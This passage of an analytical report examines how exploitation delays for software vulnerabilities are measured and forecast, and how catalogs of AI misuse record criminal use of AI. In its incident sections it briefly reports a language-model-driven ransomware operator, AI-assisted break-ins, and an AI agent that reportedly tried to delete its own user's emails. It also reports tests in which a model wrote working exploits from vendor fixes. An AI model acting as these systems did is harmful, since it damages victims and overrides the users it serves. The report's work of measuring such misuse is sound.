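A steady rise over all five years is slightly easier to detect. With 100 flaws a year, the rise would need to be about four points a year, or 16 points between 2022 and 2026, to be detectable. The yearly medians are also uncertain. If an analyst sorts 100 flaws by delay, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the delays of the 40th and 60th flaws.

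The comparison can therefore rule out a large change in how soon CISA lists flaws, but not a moderate one. In the Zero Day Clock's data, the share exploited by publication day rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2025. A rise that large in CISA's listing dates would probably have been visible, but one from 27% to 35% could easily have gone unnoticed, even though it would mean almost a third more flaws with no warning time.

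The observed shares range from 24% to 30%, which is narrow for samples this small. If the true share were 27% every year, five samples of 100 would typically span about ten percentage points. The results show no sign of a real change, but the samples are too small to rule one out.

### Whether attackers sped up before 2022

Most of the published decline came before CISA's catalog opened in November 2021 or soon after. A fixed 90-day window can't test the part before the opening, because there was no catalog to add flaws to within 90 days of their publication. *Certifying Ghosts* also makes no claim about those years, because the catalog's entries for them were backfilled.

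Older studies suggest that attackers already had fast exploits. Householder and colleagues, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, studied flaws from 2013 to 2020 and found a median of two days to the first public exploit code. Lbath and colleagues report about the same for 2020 to 2025, at one or two days. The studies may not have used identical sources, but it is hard to see a large acceleration between them.

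The mean in the older study was 91 days, so the choice of statistic matters here too.

The choice of source can matter even more. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, public exploit code follows disclosure by a median of 610 days. They use the date of the first exploit they have on record, usually from Exploit-DB or a Telegram channel, which is too late if code appeared earlier elsewhere. They also include only flaws with evidence of exploitation and exclude code that came before disclosure. The Zero Day Clock relies on dates of exploit code for many of its older flaws, so its 771-day median for 2018 could partly result from its choice of sources.

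Attackers also reacted to disclosure long before AI could help them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that in Bilge and Dumitraş's data, which start in 2008, the number of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold once a zero-day became public. Attackers were clearly watching for disclosures, though this figure doesn't measure the delay for an ordinary flaw. The unnamed study that CISA cited in 2021, which found a median delay of two days, also suggests that attackers were reacting to disclosures.

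The case for a real acceleration is weaker. Mandiant's mean fell before 2022, but its rule for including flaws also changed, and chance could explain the small rise in its share of zero-days. Attackers may well have become faster in those years, perhaps by using more zero-days, but the evidence doesn't support a fall from years to days.

### Two readings of the flat trend

One explanation for the flat trend since 2022 is that attackers don't yet use AI at scale to exploit new flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and AI helped with tactics and execution. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence team, says AI-driven discovery is growing,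 but people often confuse it with AI-driven exploitation, which "hasn't materialized".

Flaws found by AI haven't yet led to many known attacks either. Garrity found that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, which had led to 126 published CVE records, and that only one of those 126 flaws was confirmed to have been exploited. Many of the flaws were only months old, though, and attackers don't need to use the same flaws Anthropic found.

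Cost may have held attackers back. According to CrowdSec, paying for a model's output has been worthwhile only for attacks on valuable targets, but models that run on attackers' own machines are removing that limit.

Rapid7's 8% is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure the share of attacks that use AI. Investigators often can't tell how someone wrote an exploit, because criminals who use a model may leave the same traces as those who write it by hand.

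The other explanation is that attackers use AI widely, but in ways the catalogs don't capture. Attackers may have cut the time they take to exploit a flaw by hours, which listing dates can't show. CISA also requires a flaw to have a remedy before listing it, and Beardsley notes in *KEVology* that very new flaws often don't have one yet. This can delay the listing of the fastest attacks.

Attackers may also use AI in ways that don't affect the dates in a catalog. A flaw gets one entry whether attackers use it against ten companies or ten thousand. A flaw in a single company's own website usually gets no CVE record, so CISA can't list it even if an AI agent found and exploited it within minutes.

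Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records aren't yet enough to distinguish between these explanations. They add that defenders may have handled the extra findings without slowing down. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, even as the number of disclosed flaws has risen sharply.

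For attacks on newly published flaws up to mid-2026, limited use of AI is the better-supported explanation. In VulnCheck's catalog, which has looser listing rules than CISA's, the number of flaws exploited within a month was also flat. If AI had let many more attackers exploit new flaws, that number should have risen, however early in the month the attacks came. But the count wouldn't show whether attackers exploited the same flaws sooner or against more victims.

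## What catalogs of AI misuse can show about diffusion

A catalog of exploited vulnerabilities records that attackers used a flaw, but rarely what tools they used. A catalog of AI misuse includes a case only if somebody has identified AI's part in it. Catalogs of AI misuse might therefore show when criminals first used a new AI capability and when its use became common, two dates that the exploit catalogs lack. How well they do this depends on who notices a case and who decides to record it.

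### How a case gets recorded

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, this produces better records than automated collection. But it is slower, and it favors English-language media and conspicuous cases.

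The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger, automated catalog. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that mention AI. An event is an incident if an AI system led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could.

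The hazards category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is very broad. In early December 2026, it included a Swiss regulator's warning about AI-driven cyberattacks and Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction. Anyone counting misuse has to remove such entries first.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports about people who misuse their models. A case appears in these reports only if the company's staff notice an account, work out what its user is doing and decide to publish the case.

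| Source | Who decides what goes in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | ID numbers up to 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026 |
| Company threat reports | The company whose model was misused | Selected cases, with no common total |

The sources overlap. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry for Google's public allegation that a group called Outsider Enterprise used Google's Gemini model to build phishing websites. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the same database, so if its charts agree with the database, they don't independently confirm it. The EU's vulnerability database likewise doesn't independently confirm CISA's.

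Editors also have to decide what counts as one case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which reviewed more than 750 incidents, found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous and that editors can't avoid uncertainty. The database's recent entries include about 15 separate ones for fake videos and images from Kosovo, most of them about politics, but only one for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

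### Rising counts and a falling share

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Booth (2026), in TIME, gives a similar growth rate of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Monthly incidents in the OECD's data peaked at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI concludes that both the database and the OECD data show a "consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

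The OECD's own page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This can be true even if the number of incidents has risen. If incidents rise by half while AI news doubles, their share falls by a quarter. Neither the count nor the share shows whether AI has become more or less dangerous to use, because that would require knowing how many times people used it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) follows 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and measures each as a proportion of media coverage, so a theme can decline in its results while the number of cases grows.

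The count also depends on how much work the editors do. *AI Incident Roundup* lists the ID numbers that the AI Incident Database assigned from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026).

| Period in which the database added the cases | ID numbers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
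| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210, in three and a half months |

Many of the entries added since May are old cases, so the rise in entries does not necessarily mean that incidents are accelerating. Of the first 122 entries added between May and July 2026, only 41 describe incidents from those three months, while 31 describe incidents from earlier in 2026, 47 are from previous years, and three have no date. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some clusters of entries come from deliberate searches. For example, reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news and then work backward to earlier cases. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred.

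This is backfill, as in CISA's catalog, but the database records incident dates separately from entry dates, so an analyst can group cases by when they happened. Counts for recent years are then too low, because many of those years' cases haven't been entered yet. Of the 47 older cases, 37 are from 2025. If Stanford HAI counted by incident date, as its note about revisions to past years suggests, those 37 entries alone raise its 2025 total by about a tenth.

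The OECD's series has different problems. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning software with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier cases to match. It also collects articles about an event for only four days, and warns that its software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A long court case can therefore produce several entries, each dated by its news coverage. One entry about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is dated December 2, 2026, though the company agreed to the settlement in 2025.

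### From first demonstration to routine misuse

The diffusion lag is the sum of the delays between several events. Somebody demonstrates the capability, a public service offers it, and a model that anyone can download matches it. Then an attacker uses it, somebody records that use, and eventually such attacks may become routine.

Lbath and colleagues measured the early delays for systems that find or confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Their first threshold requires most of a system's results to be correct.

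| Step | Date or delay |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | About June 2025 |
| First public system | 2 months later for confirming flaws, 5 months for finding them |
| First open-weight system | April 2026, about 10 months after the first demonstration |
| First recorded misuse of this capability | No clear date |
| Routine misuse | No evidence yet |

Public systems took about nine months to produce results as reliable as a human expert's, and open-weight systems took about 14. Lbath and colleagues treat all these delays as upper bounds, because a model counts only after somebody has tried it on real software and published the results. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed models after about eight months. Other evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, estimate a lag of four to seven months.

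Evaluators can test a model as soon as it comes out. Nobody can run a similar test for criminal use, so measuring the later steps depends on incidents that come to light. An AI Incident Database entry dated July 1, 2026 describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operator that was reportedly driven by a language model and targeted a company's database. Another entry, dated a week later, describes an attacker who reportedly used AI to break into an Amazon cloud account for extortion. In early December, the OECD's monitor listed a Microsoft report that attackers had used an AI-assisted tool called CyberStrikeAI to break into an internet provider's servers within minutes.

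The June 2025 and July 2026 dates are for different capabilities, so the 13 months between them don't measure how long criminals took to catch up. A ransomware operator can use a model to run an attack through stolen passwords or well-known flaws without asking it to find new ones. To measure the lag for one capability, an analyst needs a case with a record of what the AI did and, preferably, which model did it.

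Many records of AI misuse don't name the models involved. In late October 2026, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted exploits on the website of the research organization Epoch AI. According to Epoch's report, the firm identified them as publicly available frontier models. The report doesn't name the models or their developers because Epoch hadn't verified which ones were involved. That was a reasonable decision, but the case therefore can't help date the spread of any particular model's abilities.

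There is even less evidence about routine misuse. In the roundup for May to July 2026, Atherton placed 11 of the 148 new entries in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Several of those don't involve criminals breaking into computers. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete its own user's emails. Without knowing what share of intrusions involve AI agents, we can't say that such attacks have become common.

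### Why attackers may not need the new capability

A long gap between the open-weight model and routine misuse could mean that attackers lack the skill to use the model, or that they have little reason to. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that making bugs easier to find doesn't directly make attackers more capable, because attackers choose the easiest way in. They cite Verizon's 2025 breach study, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with the abuse of passwords and other credentials, and 16% with phishing.

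Old flaws also often take little effort to exploit. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. An attacker who can choose among unpatched systems gains little from a model that can find a new flaw.

A long lag doesn't prove that a capability is hard to acquire. If defenders patched faster, or if running a model became cheaper than buying stolen passwords, attackers might adopt a capability that had been available for a year. The recorded lag would then be long, but adoption could be sudden.

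### The first recorded case

Analysts who want a single date for the start of misuse often take the first known case. That date depends heavily on how many cases go unnoticed. If criminals misuse a capability λ times a month and observers detect and record each misuse with probability p, the expected wait for the first recorded case is

1 / (λp).

If a model is misused ten times a month and observers detect 2% of misuses, the expected wait until the first detection is 1 / (10 × 0.02), or five months. If observers raise the detection rate to 10%, the wait falls to one month. An analyst comparing two models with these detection rates could conclude that criminals took up the second one five times as fast, even though only the detection rate differed.

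The first recorded case also comes late. By then, criminals will on average have misused the capability about 50 times if the detection rate is 2%, or about ten times if it is 10%.

Luck affects the recorded lag as much as detection does. If the misuses happen independently and the detection rate stays at 2%, there is a one in ten chance that the first recorded case comes within 16 days, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 11 months. Two capabilities that criminals adopted at the same pace could therefore have recorded lags of two weeks and a year.

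Waiting for more recorded cases makes the date more precise but doesn't correct the bias from incomplete detection. At a detection rate of 2%, the tenth recorded case arrives after an average of 50 months, with a typical error of about a third of that average. For the first case, the typical error is as large as the average itself. Raising detection to 10% cuts the average wait for the tenth case to ten months.

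Better detection changes the date of the first recorded case less when misuse is growing than when it is steady, but the difference is still large. Suppose criminals start with one misuse a month and the rate doubles every three months. An analyst should expect one recorded case after about 11 months if 2% of misuses are detected, and after about five months if 10% are.

The earliest known date for a capability can depend on a single source, even after a thorough search. Lbath and colleagues tested their estimated delays by removing the earliest source at either end. Their estimate of how long public systems took to reach expert reliability went from nine months to a range of 0.2 to 9.7 months. Their estimate of how long open-weight systems took to find flaws with mostly correct results went from ten months to a range of 8 to 16. They had collected more than 50,000 sources about systems whose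 makers usually want publicity. Since criminals don't want publicity, the earliest known date for a type of misuse is likely to be even less reliable.

### What observers of AI misuse can't see

Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities also miss some cases, but a security company can recognize an attack on a known flaw from the network traffic the attack produces. AI misuse is harder to recognize because the same attack can come from a person or a model.

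An AI company has the best view of misuse because it can read what users ask its models to do, but it sees only its own platform. If it bans a group of criminals and they move to a competitor, its count of misuse cases falls, while the competitor's rises only if the competitor detects them. Differences between two companies' threat reports may therefore reflect their customers, their monitoring or their willingness to publish.

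A model that runs on an attacker's own computer leaves no log with its developer. This matters most when measuring diffusion, because recorded misuse can fall as a capability spreads. Suppose 100 criminals misuse a capability in one year, 90 of them through hosted services. If the companies running those services catch and report 10% of the 90, they report nine cases. The next year, 200 criminals misuse it but only 50 use hosted services, so at the same rate the companies report five cases, even though misuse has doubled.

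Victims and investigators may have to guess whether an attacker used AI. The OECD's monitor mentions an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in which AI tools were "likely" involved. As more people come to expect AI in every attack, investigators may look for it more often and journalists may mention it more readily. The number of attacks attributed to AI would then rise even if attackers' methods stayed the same. Attackers could also hide their use of AI, which would lower the count.

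Both public catalogs depend largely on news reports, and the press covers each kind of misuse mainly while it is new. The first ransomware attack run by a language model is news, but the five hundredth may not be. News-based catalogs are therefore better evidence that a kind of misuse has happened at least once than that it has become routine. Entries involving a capability could even become rarer once criminals use it routinely.

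Researchers who discover that a model is easy to misuse sometimes have no one to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, were among the problems vendors most often ruled out of scope. Criminals also use jailbreaks to get help from hosted models, and a vendor that refuses reports of them is less likely to learn about a method before criminals use it.

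The AI Incident Database has tried to fill some of these gaps by asking companies for their accounts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the database began tagging official responses from developers and from the organizations that use their systems, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity. Companies provided very few responses, so most entries still contain what reporters could find out and lack the logs that would show when the misuse began.

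### Reporting lag and new reporting duties

The Taiwanese romance scam shows how long a case can take to surface. Prosecutors say the group began creating fake dating profiles in 2022. They announced charges against 57 people on September 2, 2026, and the report in the AI Incident Database is dated November 14. It's unclear when the AI misuse began, because the group may have started using voice-changing software after it created its first profiles.

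The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of reporting lag, defined as the time between an incident and the first published report of it. For the Taiwanese case, that would be roughly four years. This lag excludes the ten more weeks the case took to reach the database, a delay that analysts also have to allow for when counting recent cases.

Catalogs of AI misuse can date the incident, the first report and the entry separately, which makes nowcasting possible in a way that most exploitation dates don't. Nowcasting is still hard because the lags between these dates vary so much across kinds of misuse. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, while a fraud may stay hidden until the police finish an investigation. An analyst who used the short lags of fake videos to estimate how many frauds were missing would get an estimate that was far too low.

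New laws will also change the lag. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, in most cases within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows 72 hours. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so they won't cover most scams and ordinary break-ins. They also put the duty on developers, who can't report misuse they don't know about, including most misuse of downloaded models.

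Faster reporting of the incidents that catalogs do cover could briefly look like a surge in misuse. Suppose ten reportable incidents happen every month, and companies used to make each one public after three months. In January 2027, they switch to reporting within days. From January to March, they publish both the delayed reports from October to December and reports of new incidents. The monthly count doubles to 20 during that period and then returns to ten, although the number of incidents per month never changed.

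An analyst can avoid this by grouping cases by incident date. That won't correct for the longer-term effect that companies may now report incidents they would once have kept to themselves. Public catalogs will include these incidents only if the states or the companies publish them with their dates.

### Flaws that AI discovered

Another way to look for diffusion is to follow the vulnerabilities that AI systems find. Garrity combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, checked them against VulnCheck's catalog, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061. VulnCheck saw attacks using four of those 14 on its own decoy machines.

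That 1.3% share is close to Garrity's 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. Garrity's figure is the number of flaws first seen exploited in those six months, including some that were years old, divided by the number of new CVE records. With 495 such flaws, that ratio implies about 35,000 new records. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws in those new records within 31 days, or about 0.6%.

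Many of the AI-discovered flaws were also recent, so 0.6% may be a fairer benchmark than 1.4%. By that benchmark, attackers exploited AI-discovered flaws about twice as often as other new ones. Other factors could explain the difference. Some of the 1,061 flaws had been public for much longer than a month, and researchers tend to point AI at widely used software, which attackers also prefer. With only 14 exploited flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. A proper test would match each AI-discovered flaw with others of the same age, severity and type of software.

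Even that test would measure what attackers do with flaws that defenders found and published, but not how many flaws attackers use AI to find. A researcher who finds a flaw with a model may credit the model in the CVE record, but a criminal who does the same has good reason not to disclose it. If someone later notices the attack and reports the flaw, the CVE record will name that person as the finder, and the flaw will be counted as found without AI.

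## Forecasts of attack speed and how corrections would change them

The Zero Day Clock also extends its trend to predict the years when time to exploit will fall to one hour and then one minute. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported these years as 2026 and 2028. Tom's Hardware later gave 2027 for one hour and no date for one minute. Strike's *1 minute* repeats a forecast from the venture capital firm a16z that time to exploit will be one minute in 2027, but adds that the figure is disputed and that the Clock has since revised its method.

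### How the projection works

The "About" page of the Zero Day Clock gives the formula as

a · e^(−b(year − 2018)).

Here a is the curve's height in 2018 and b sets how fast it falls. The Clock fits both by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the yearly medians. It then extends the curve past the last year of data.

Repeating this fit with the nine yearly medians in the Zero Day Clock's guide gives a ≈ 794 and b ≈ 0.63, a decline of about 46% a year. The curve reaches one day in 2028, the same year that *Certifying Ghosts* reports for the Clock's own fit. But it doesn't reach one hour until 2033 or one minute until 2040, so the dates in circulation, which are 6 to 13 years earlier, must come from another calculation. According to *Certifying Ghosts*, the site's milestones follow the mean, but fitting the same formula to the guide's means gives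 even later dates.

| Data fitted | R² | One day | One hour | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, 2018–2026 | 0.986 | 2028 | 2033 | 2040 |
| Medians, 2022–2026 | Over 0.999 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Trimmed means, 2018–2026 | 0.977 | 2037 | 2046 | 2058 |

R² measures the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. All three curves fit very well, but their forecasts for the one-minute mark range from 2026 to 2058. The fit that starts in 2022 is nearly perfect because only two of its five medians are far above zero, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through almost any two points.

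The Clock's median for 2025 is already zero, which is less than a minute. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so it can't describe this series.

### Why an R² of 0.98 means little here

The Clock's audit lists an R² of at least 0.98 among the checks its model passed. But R² is calculated from squared gaps, so it gives the most weight to the largest medians, which are also the oldest.

| Year | Clock's median (days) | Fitted curve (days) | Share of the total squared error |
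|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 794 | 6% |
| 2019 | 485 | 425 | 43% |
| 2020 | 231 | 227 | 0% |
| 2021 | 68 | 122 | 35% |
| 2022 | 68 | 65 | 0% |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 35 | 10% |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 19 | 4% |
| 2025 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| 2026 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The curve is 37 times too high for 2024, but this adds only 4% to the error, while a 12% miss for 2019 adds 43%. If the decline had stopped and the last four medians had all been 30 days, the same curve would have an R² of 0.985 instead of 0.986.

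The early years determine the curve but have the worst data. Brian Martin, writing as jericho, objected to starting in 2018 because almost nobody was tracking exploited vulnerabilities then. The most recent years have little effect on the curve, and right truncation makes their medians too low.

### The same fit with attackers who never change

The invented attackers who never change their speed have a true median time to exploit of 168 days. The next table shows the medians that a catalog of their attacks would give on May 11, 2026, the date of the Clock's audit, with each year's flaws followed only until then. The first set of medians reflects this truncation alone. The second also includes the effect of a catalog that opened on November 3, 2021 and recorded all earlier attacks under that date.

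| Year | Truncation only (days) | Truncation and catalog launch (days) | Clock's median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 167 | 1,231 | 771 |
| 2019 | 166 | 879 | 485 |
| 2020 | 163 | 544 | 231 |
| 2021 | 158 | 251 | 68 |
| 2022 | 147 | 147 | 68 |
| 2023 | 126 | 126 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 84 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation alone produces a false decline of about 15% a year. The curve fits poorly (R² = 0.67) because the medians stay almost level for years and then drop suddenly. Adding the catalog launch raises the false decline to about 38% a year and R² to 0.987, slightly higher than for the Clock's real data. Extending that curve gives a predicted time to exploit of one hour in 2039, although these attackers never get faster.

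The example shows that a high R² can result either from attackers speeding up or from a catalog opening partway through the series. It doesn't explain the Clock's figures, however. The Clock's medians for 2022 to 2024 are much lower than the invented ones, so real attackers were faster in those years than those in the example. The Clock also takes some early dates from public exploit code, so it is less sensitive than a copy of CISA's catalog would be to that catalog's launch.

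### A European version of the Clock

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, of the robot security company Alias Robotics, argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI agents undermine the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security when they put it on the market, and he thinks that assessment now goes out of date too quickly. To support this, he repeated the Clock's exercise with 1,632 exploited vulnerabilities from the EU's database, measuring the time from publication to catalog entry.

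His exponential curve has an R² of 0.90 and reaches a one-day median in 2026 and a one-hour median in 2030. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 2029 for the one-day median and doesn't explain the difference.

Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges most of the weaknesses. He withdraws his description of the European data as a wholly separate corpus, because 99.8% of these flaws are also in CISA's catalog. He calls the Clock's curve descriptive and warns that its milestone dates assume the recent slope will continue. His main conclusion, that defenders already have no time to patch the median exploited flaw before an attack, is about the present.

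He also says he doesn't rely on flaws published before the catalog existed, because backfill inflates their delays. But he then describes a fall within three years from roughly 200 days, the median for 2021, to single digits. CISA's catalog opened on November 3, 2021, when 84% of the year had passed. Even if flaws had come out evenly through 2021 and attackers had exploited every one on the day of publication, the median recorded delay would still be at least 124 days.

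His other measure has the same problem. The share of flaws listed by publication day rises from near zero to between 30% and 43%, but CISA couldn't list any flaws that quickly before its catalog began in November 2021. Even if it had listed 27% of the flaws published in the last two months of 2021 by publication day, the share for the whole year would be only about 4%.

Excluding all of 2021 avoids this bias, but using the same 90-day window for every year removes most of the remaining drop in the European median.

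### What each correction would do

Some corrections would make the decline less steep, while others would make it steeper. The table shows how each would change the measured time to exploit.

| Correction | Older years | Recent years | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for right truncation | Almost no change | Longer | Less steep |
| Or count only flaws exploited within 90 days | Much shorter | Slightly shorter | Less steep |
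| Replace launch and backfill dates with attack dates | Much shorter | Little change | Less steep |
| Replace other listing dates with attack dates | Shorter | Shorter | Less steep if listing has become faster |
| Use attacks instead of exploit code as the end point | Unknown | No change | Unknown |
| Start from public disclosure instead of the CVE record | Longer | Longer | Unknown |
| Hold sensors and types of software constant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
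| Keep negative values instead of setting them to zero | Almost no change | Shorter, possibly below zero | Steeper |
| Add early attacks that investigators find later | Slightly shorter | Shorter | Steeper |

The first two rows are alternative corrections for the same problem. The correction in the last row makes the decline steeper because investigators have had less time to look into attacks on recent flaws.

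The corrections with the largest known effects all make the decline less steep. If CISA's listing date is the only date available for a flaw published in mid-2018, correcting the launch dates alone could shorten its delay by more than three years. Keeping negative values could make the recent median negative, but it can't restore the long decline before that.

### A revised forecast

The best forecast from CISA's catalog for vulnerabilities published in 2027 is no change. Among those listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time to listing should again be two to five days. The yearly samples are small, so a moderate change could go unnoticed.

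VulnCheck's catalog allows a more testable forecast. In each recent half-year, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. If nothing changes, the next complete half-year count should fall between roughly 170 and 230, allowing for chance variation. A count well outside that range would suggest that attackers had changed their behavior or that VulnCheck had changed how it finds attacks.

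Defenders probably get no warning for a quarter to slightly more than half of exploited flaws. The low estimate comes from CISA's listing dates, which miss many zero-days, and the high estimate comes from a separate list of zero-days.

It isn't possible to say how much faster attackers are now than in 2018, because the median then may have been many months, as the Clock's data suggest, or only two days, as in the unnamed study that CISA cited. There is also no sound basis for saying when attackers reach one-hour or one-minute exploitation. Most exploitation dates have no time of day, so these catalogs couldn't confirm it if they did.

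These forecasts assume that attackers will go on behaving as they did until mid-2026. Tests of AI systems give some reason to doubt that.

### Forecasts from capability tests

When a vendor fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the software's old and new versions to work out what was wrong. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how well Anthropic's models could do this with recent fixes for the Firefox browser and Windows. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, the first in under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. It did the same for 8 of 21 Windows fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, although the source code for Windows isn't public.

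The results show that someone with such a model could write some exploits within hours of a fix, but not how long real attacks take. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. If writing an exploit takes ten days and the other steps take five more, a model that writes it in an hour shortens the attack from 15 days to about five.

The tests were also easier than real attacks in some ways. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, and the Windows exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine.

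The average speed depends on how failures are counted. Mythos Preview had no exploit for ten of the 18 Firefox fixes when its trials ended, so those ten times are right-censored. The median time for the eight successes is hours, but there is no median for all 18 because fewer than half succeeded. A forecast based only on the successes would overstate attack speed, as would one based only on a catalog of exploited flaws, because both leave out the flaws that were not exploited.

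Xiao and colleagues compare their results with Mandiant's 2020 analysis and say that 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities in it took a month or more to exploit. But Mandiant's percentages imply that attackers exploited about 16 of the 25 within a month. Human attackers were therefore faster than this comparison suggests, though still much slower than the model.

AI could also increase the number of apparent zero-days. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before users get the new version, with a median gap of 19 days for the fixes in the test. During that gap, an attacker could use a model to work out the flaw from its fix and exploit it before the CVE record came out. The Clock would count the attack as a zero-day with a negative time to exploit, even though the attacker had learned of the flaw from its fix.

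Capability tests have been better at forecasting which tools attackers will be able to get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. By that estimate, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, released in April, on these tasks between August and November 2026. GLM 5.3 came out in August, and Lbath and colleagues report that it developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at the time of each release.

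To forecast attack speed from this, an analyst would also need to know how many attackers will adopt such models, how soon, and how much of their time they now spend writing exploits. No one has reliable figures for these.

### Whether AI caused the decline

Tom's Hardware credits AI with shrinking the time to exploit from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026. Resilient Cyber says AI fundamentally changed exploitation around 2024. By then, most of the reported decline had already happened. More than 99% of the total fall in the Clock's median occurred between 2018 and 2023, and its trimmed mean dropped by more than half between 2021 and 2023.

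AI systems began to show relevant abilities only after that. *Certifying Ghosts* cites an April 2024 study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. Later that year, Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Mayoral-Vilches says he doesn't attribute the earlier decline to AI agents, although he thinks they will remove whatever time defenders have left.

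AI could still have caused some of the decline since 2023. But truncation distorts the Clock's figures most in this period, and with equal follow-up there is no noticeable acceleration through mid-2026.

### Whether patching rules depend on the trend

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that tells US federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix vulnerabilities. The deadline depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. For internet-facing systems with a flaw in the catalog, the deadlines are:

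| | Attacker gains partial control | Attacker gains full control |
|---|---|---|
| Attack can be automated | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Attack can't be automated | 2 weeks | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |

Cybersecurity Dive reports longer deadlines for flaws that attackers aren't yet exploiting and for systems that aren't exposed to the internet. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory by the same date.

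Attack speed was part of the reason for the directive. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to fix systems open to automated mass attacks.

But the benefit of the three-day deadline doesn't depend on the trend. The deadline applies to flaws that attackers are already known to use, so its benefit depends on how likely they are to attack an unpatched system in the coming days. If that chance is 1% a day, the system has about a 13% chance of being attacked over two weeks, compared with 3% over three days. The shorter deadline prevents the same number of attacks whether the first attack anywhere came an hour after the flaw was published or a year after.

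It would remain useful even if the one-minute forecast came true. Time to exploit ends with the first recorded attack on anyone, and most organizations with the flaw may not be attacked until days or weeks later. Patching can't undo a break-in that has already happened, so the directive also requires agencies to check for one in the most serious cases.

Whether a three-day deadline is worth the effort depends on the present risk and on how many flaws qualify. The Record reports that at one agency CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed fixing that fast, while more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. If CISA adds flaws to its catalog more quickly, the workload will grow even if attackers are no faster.

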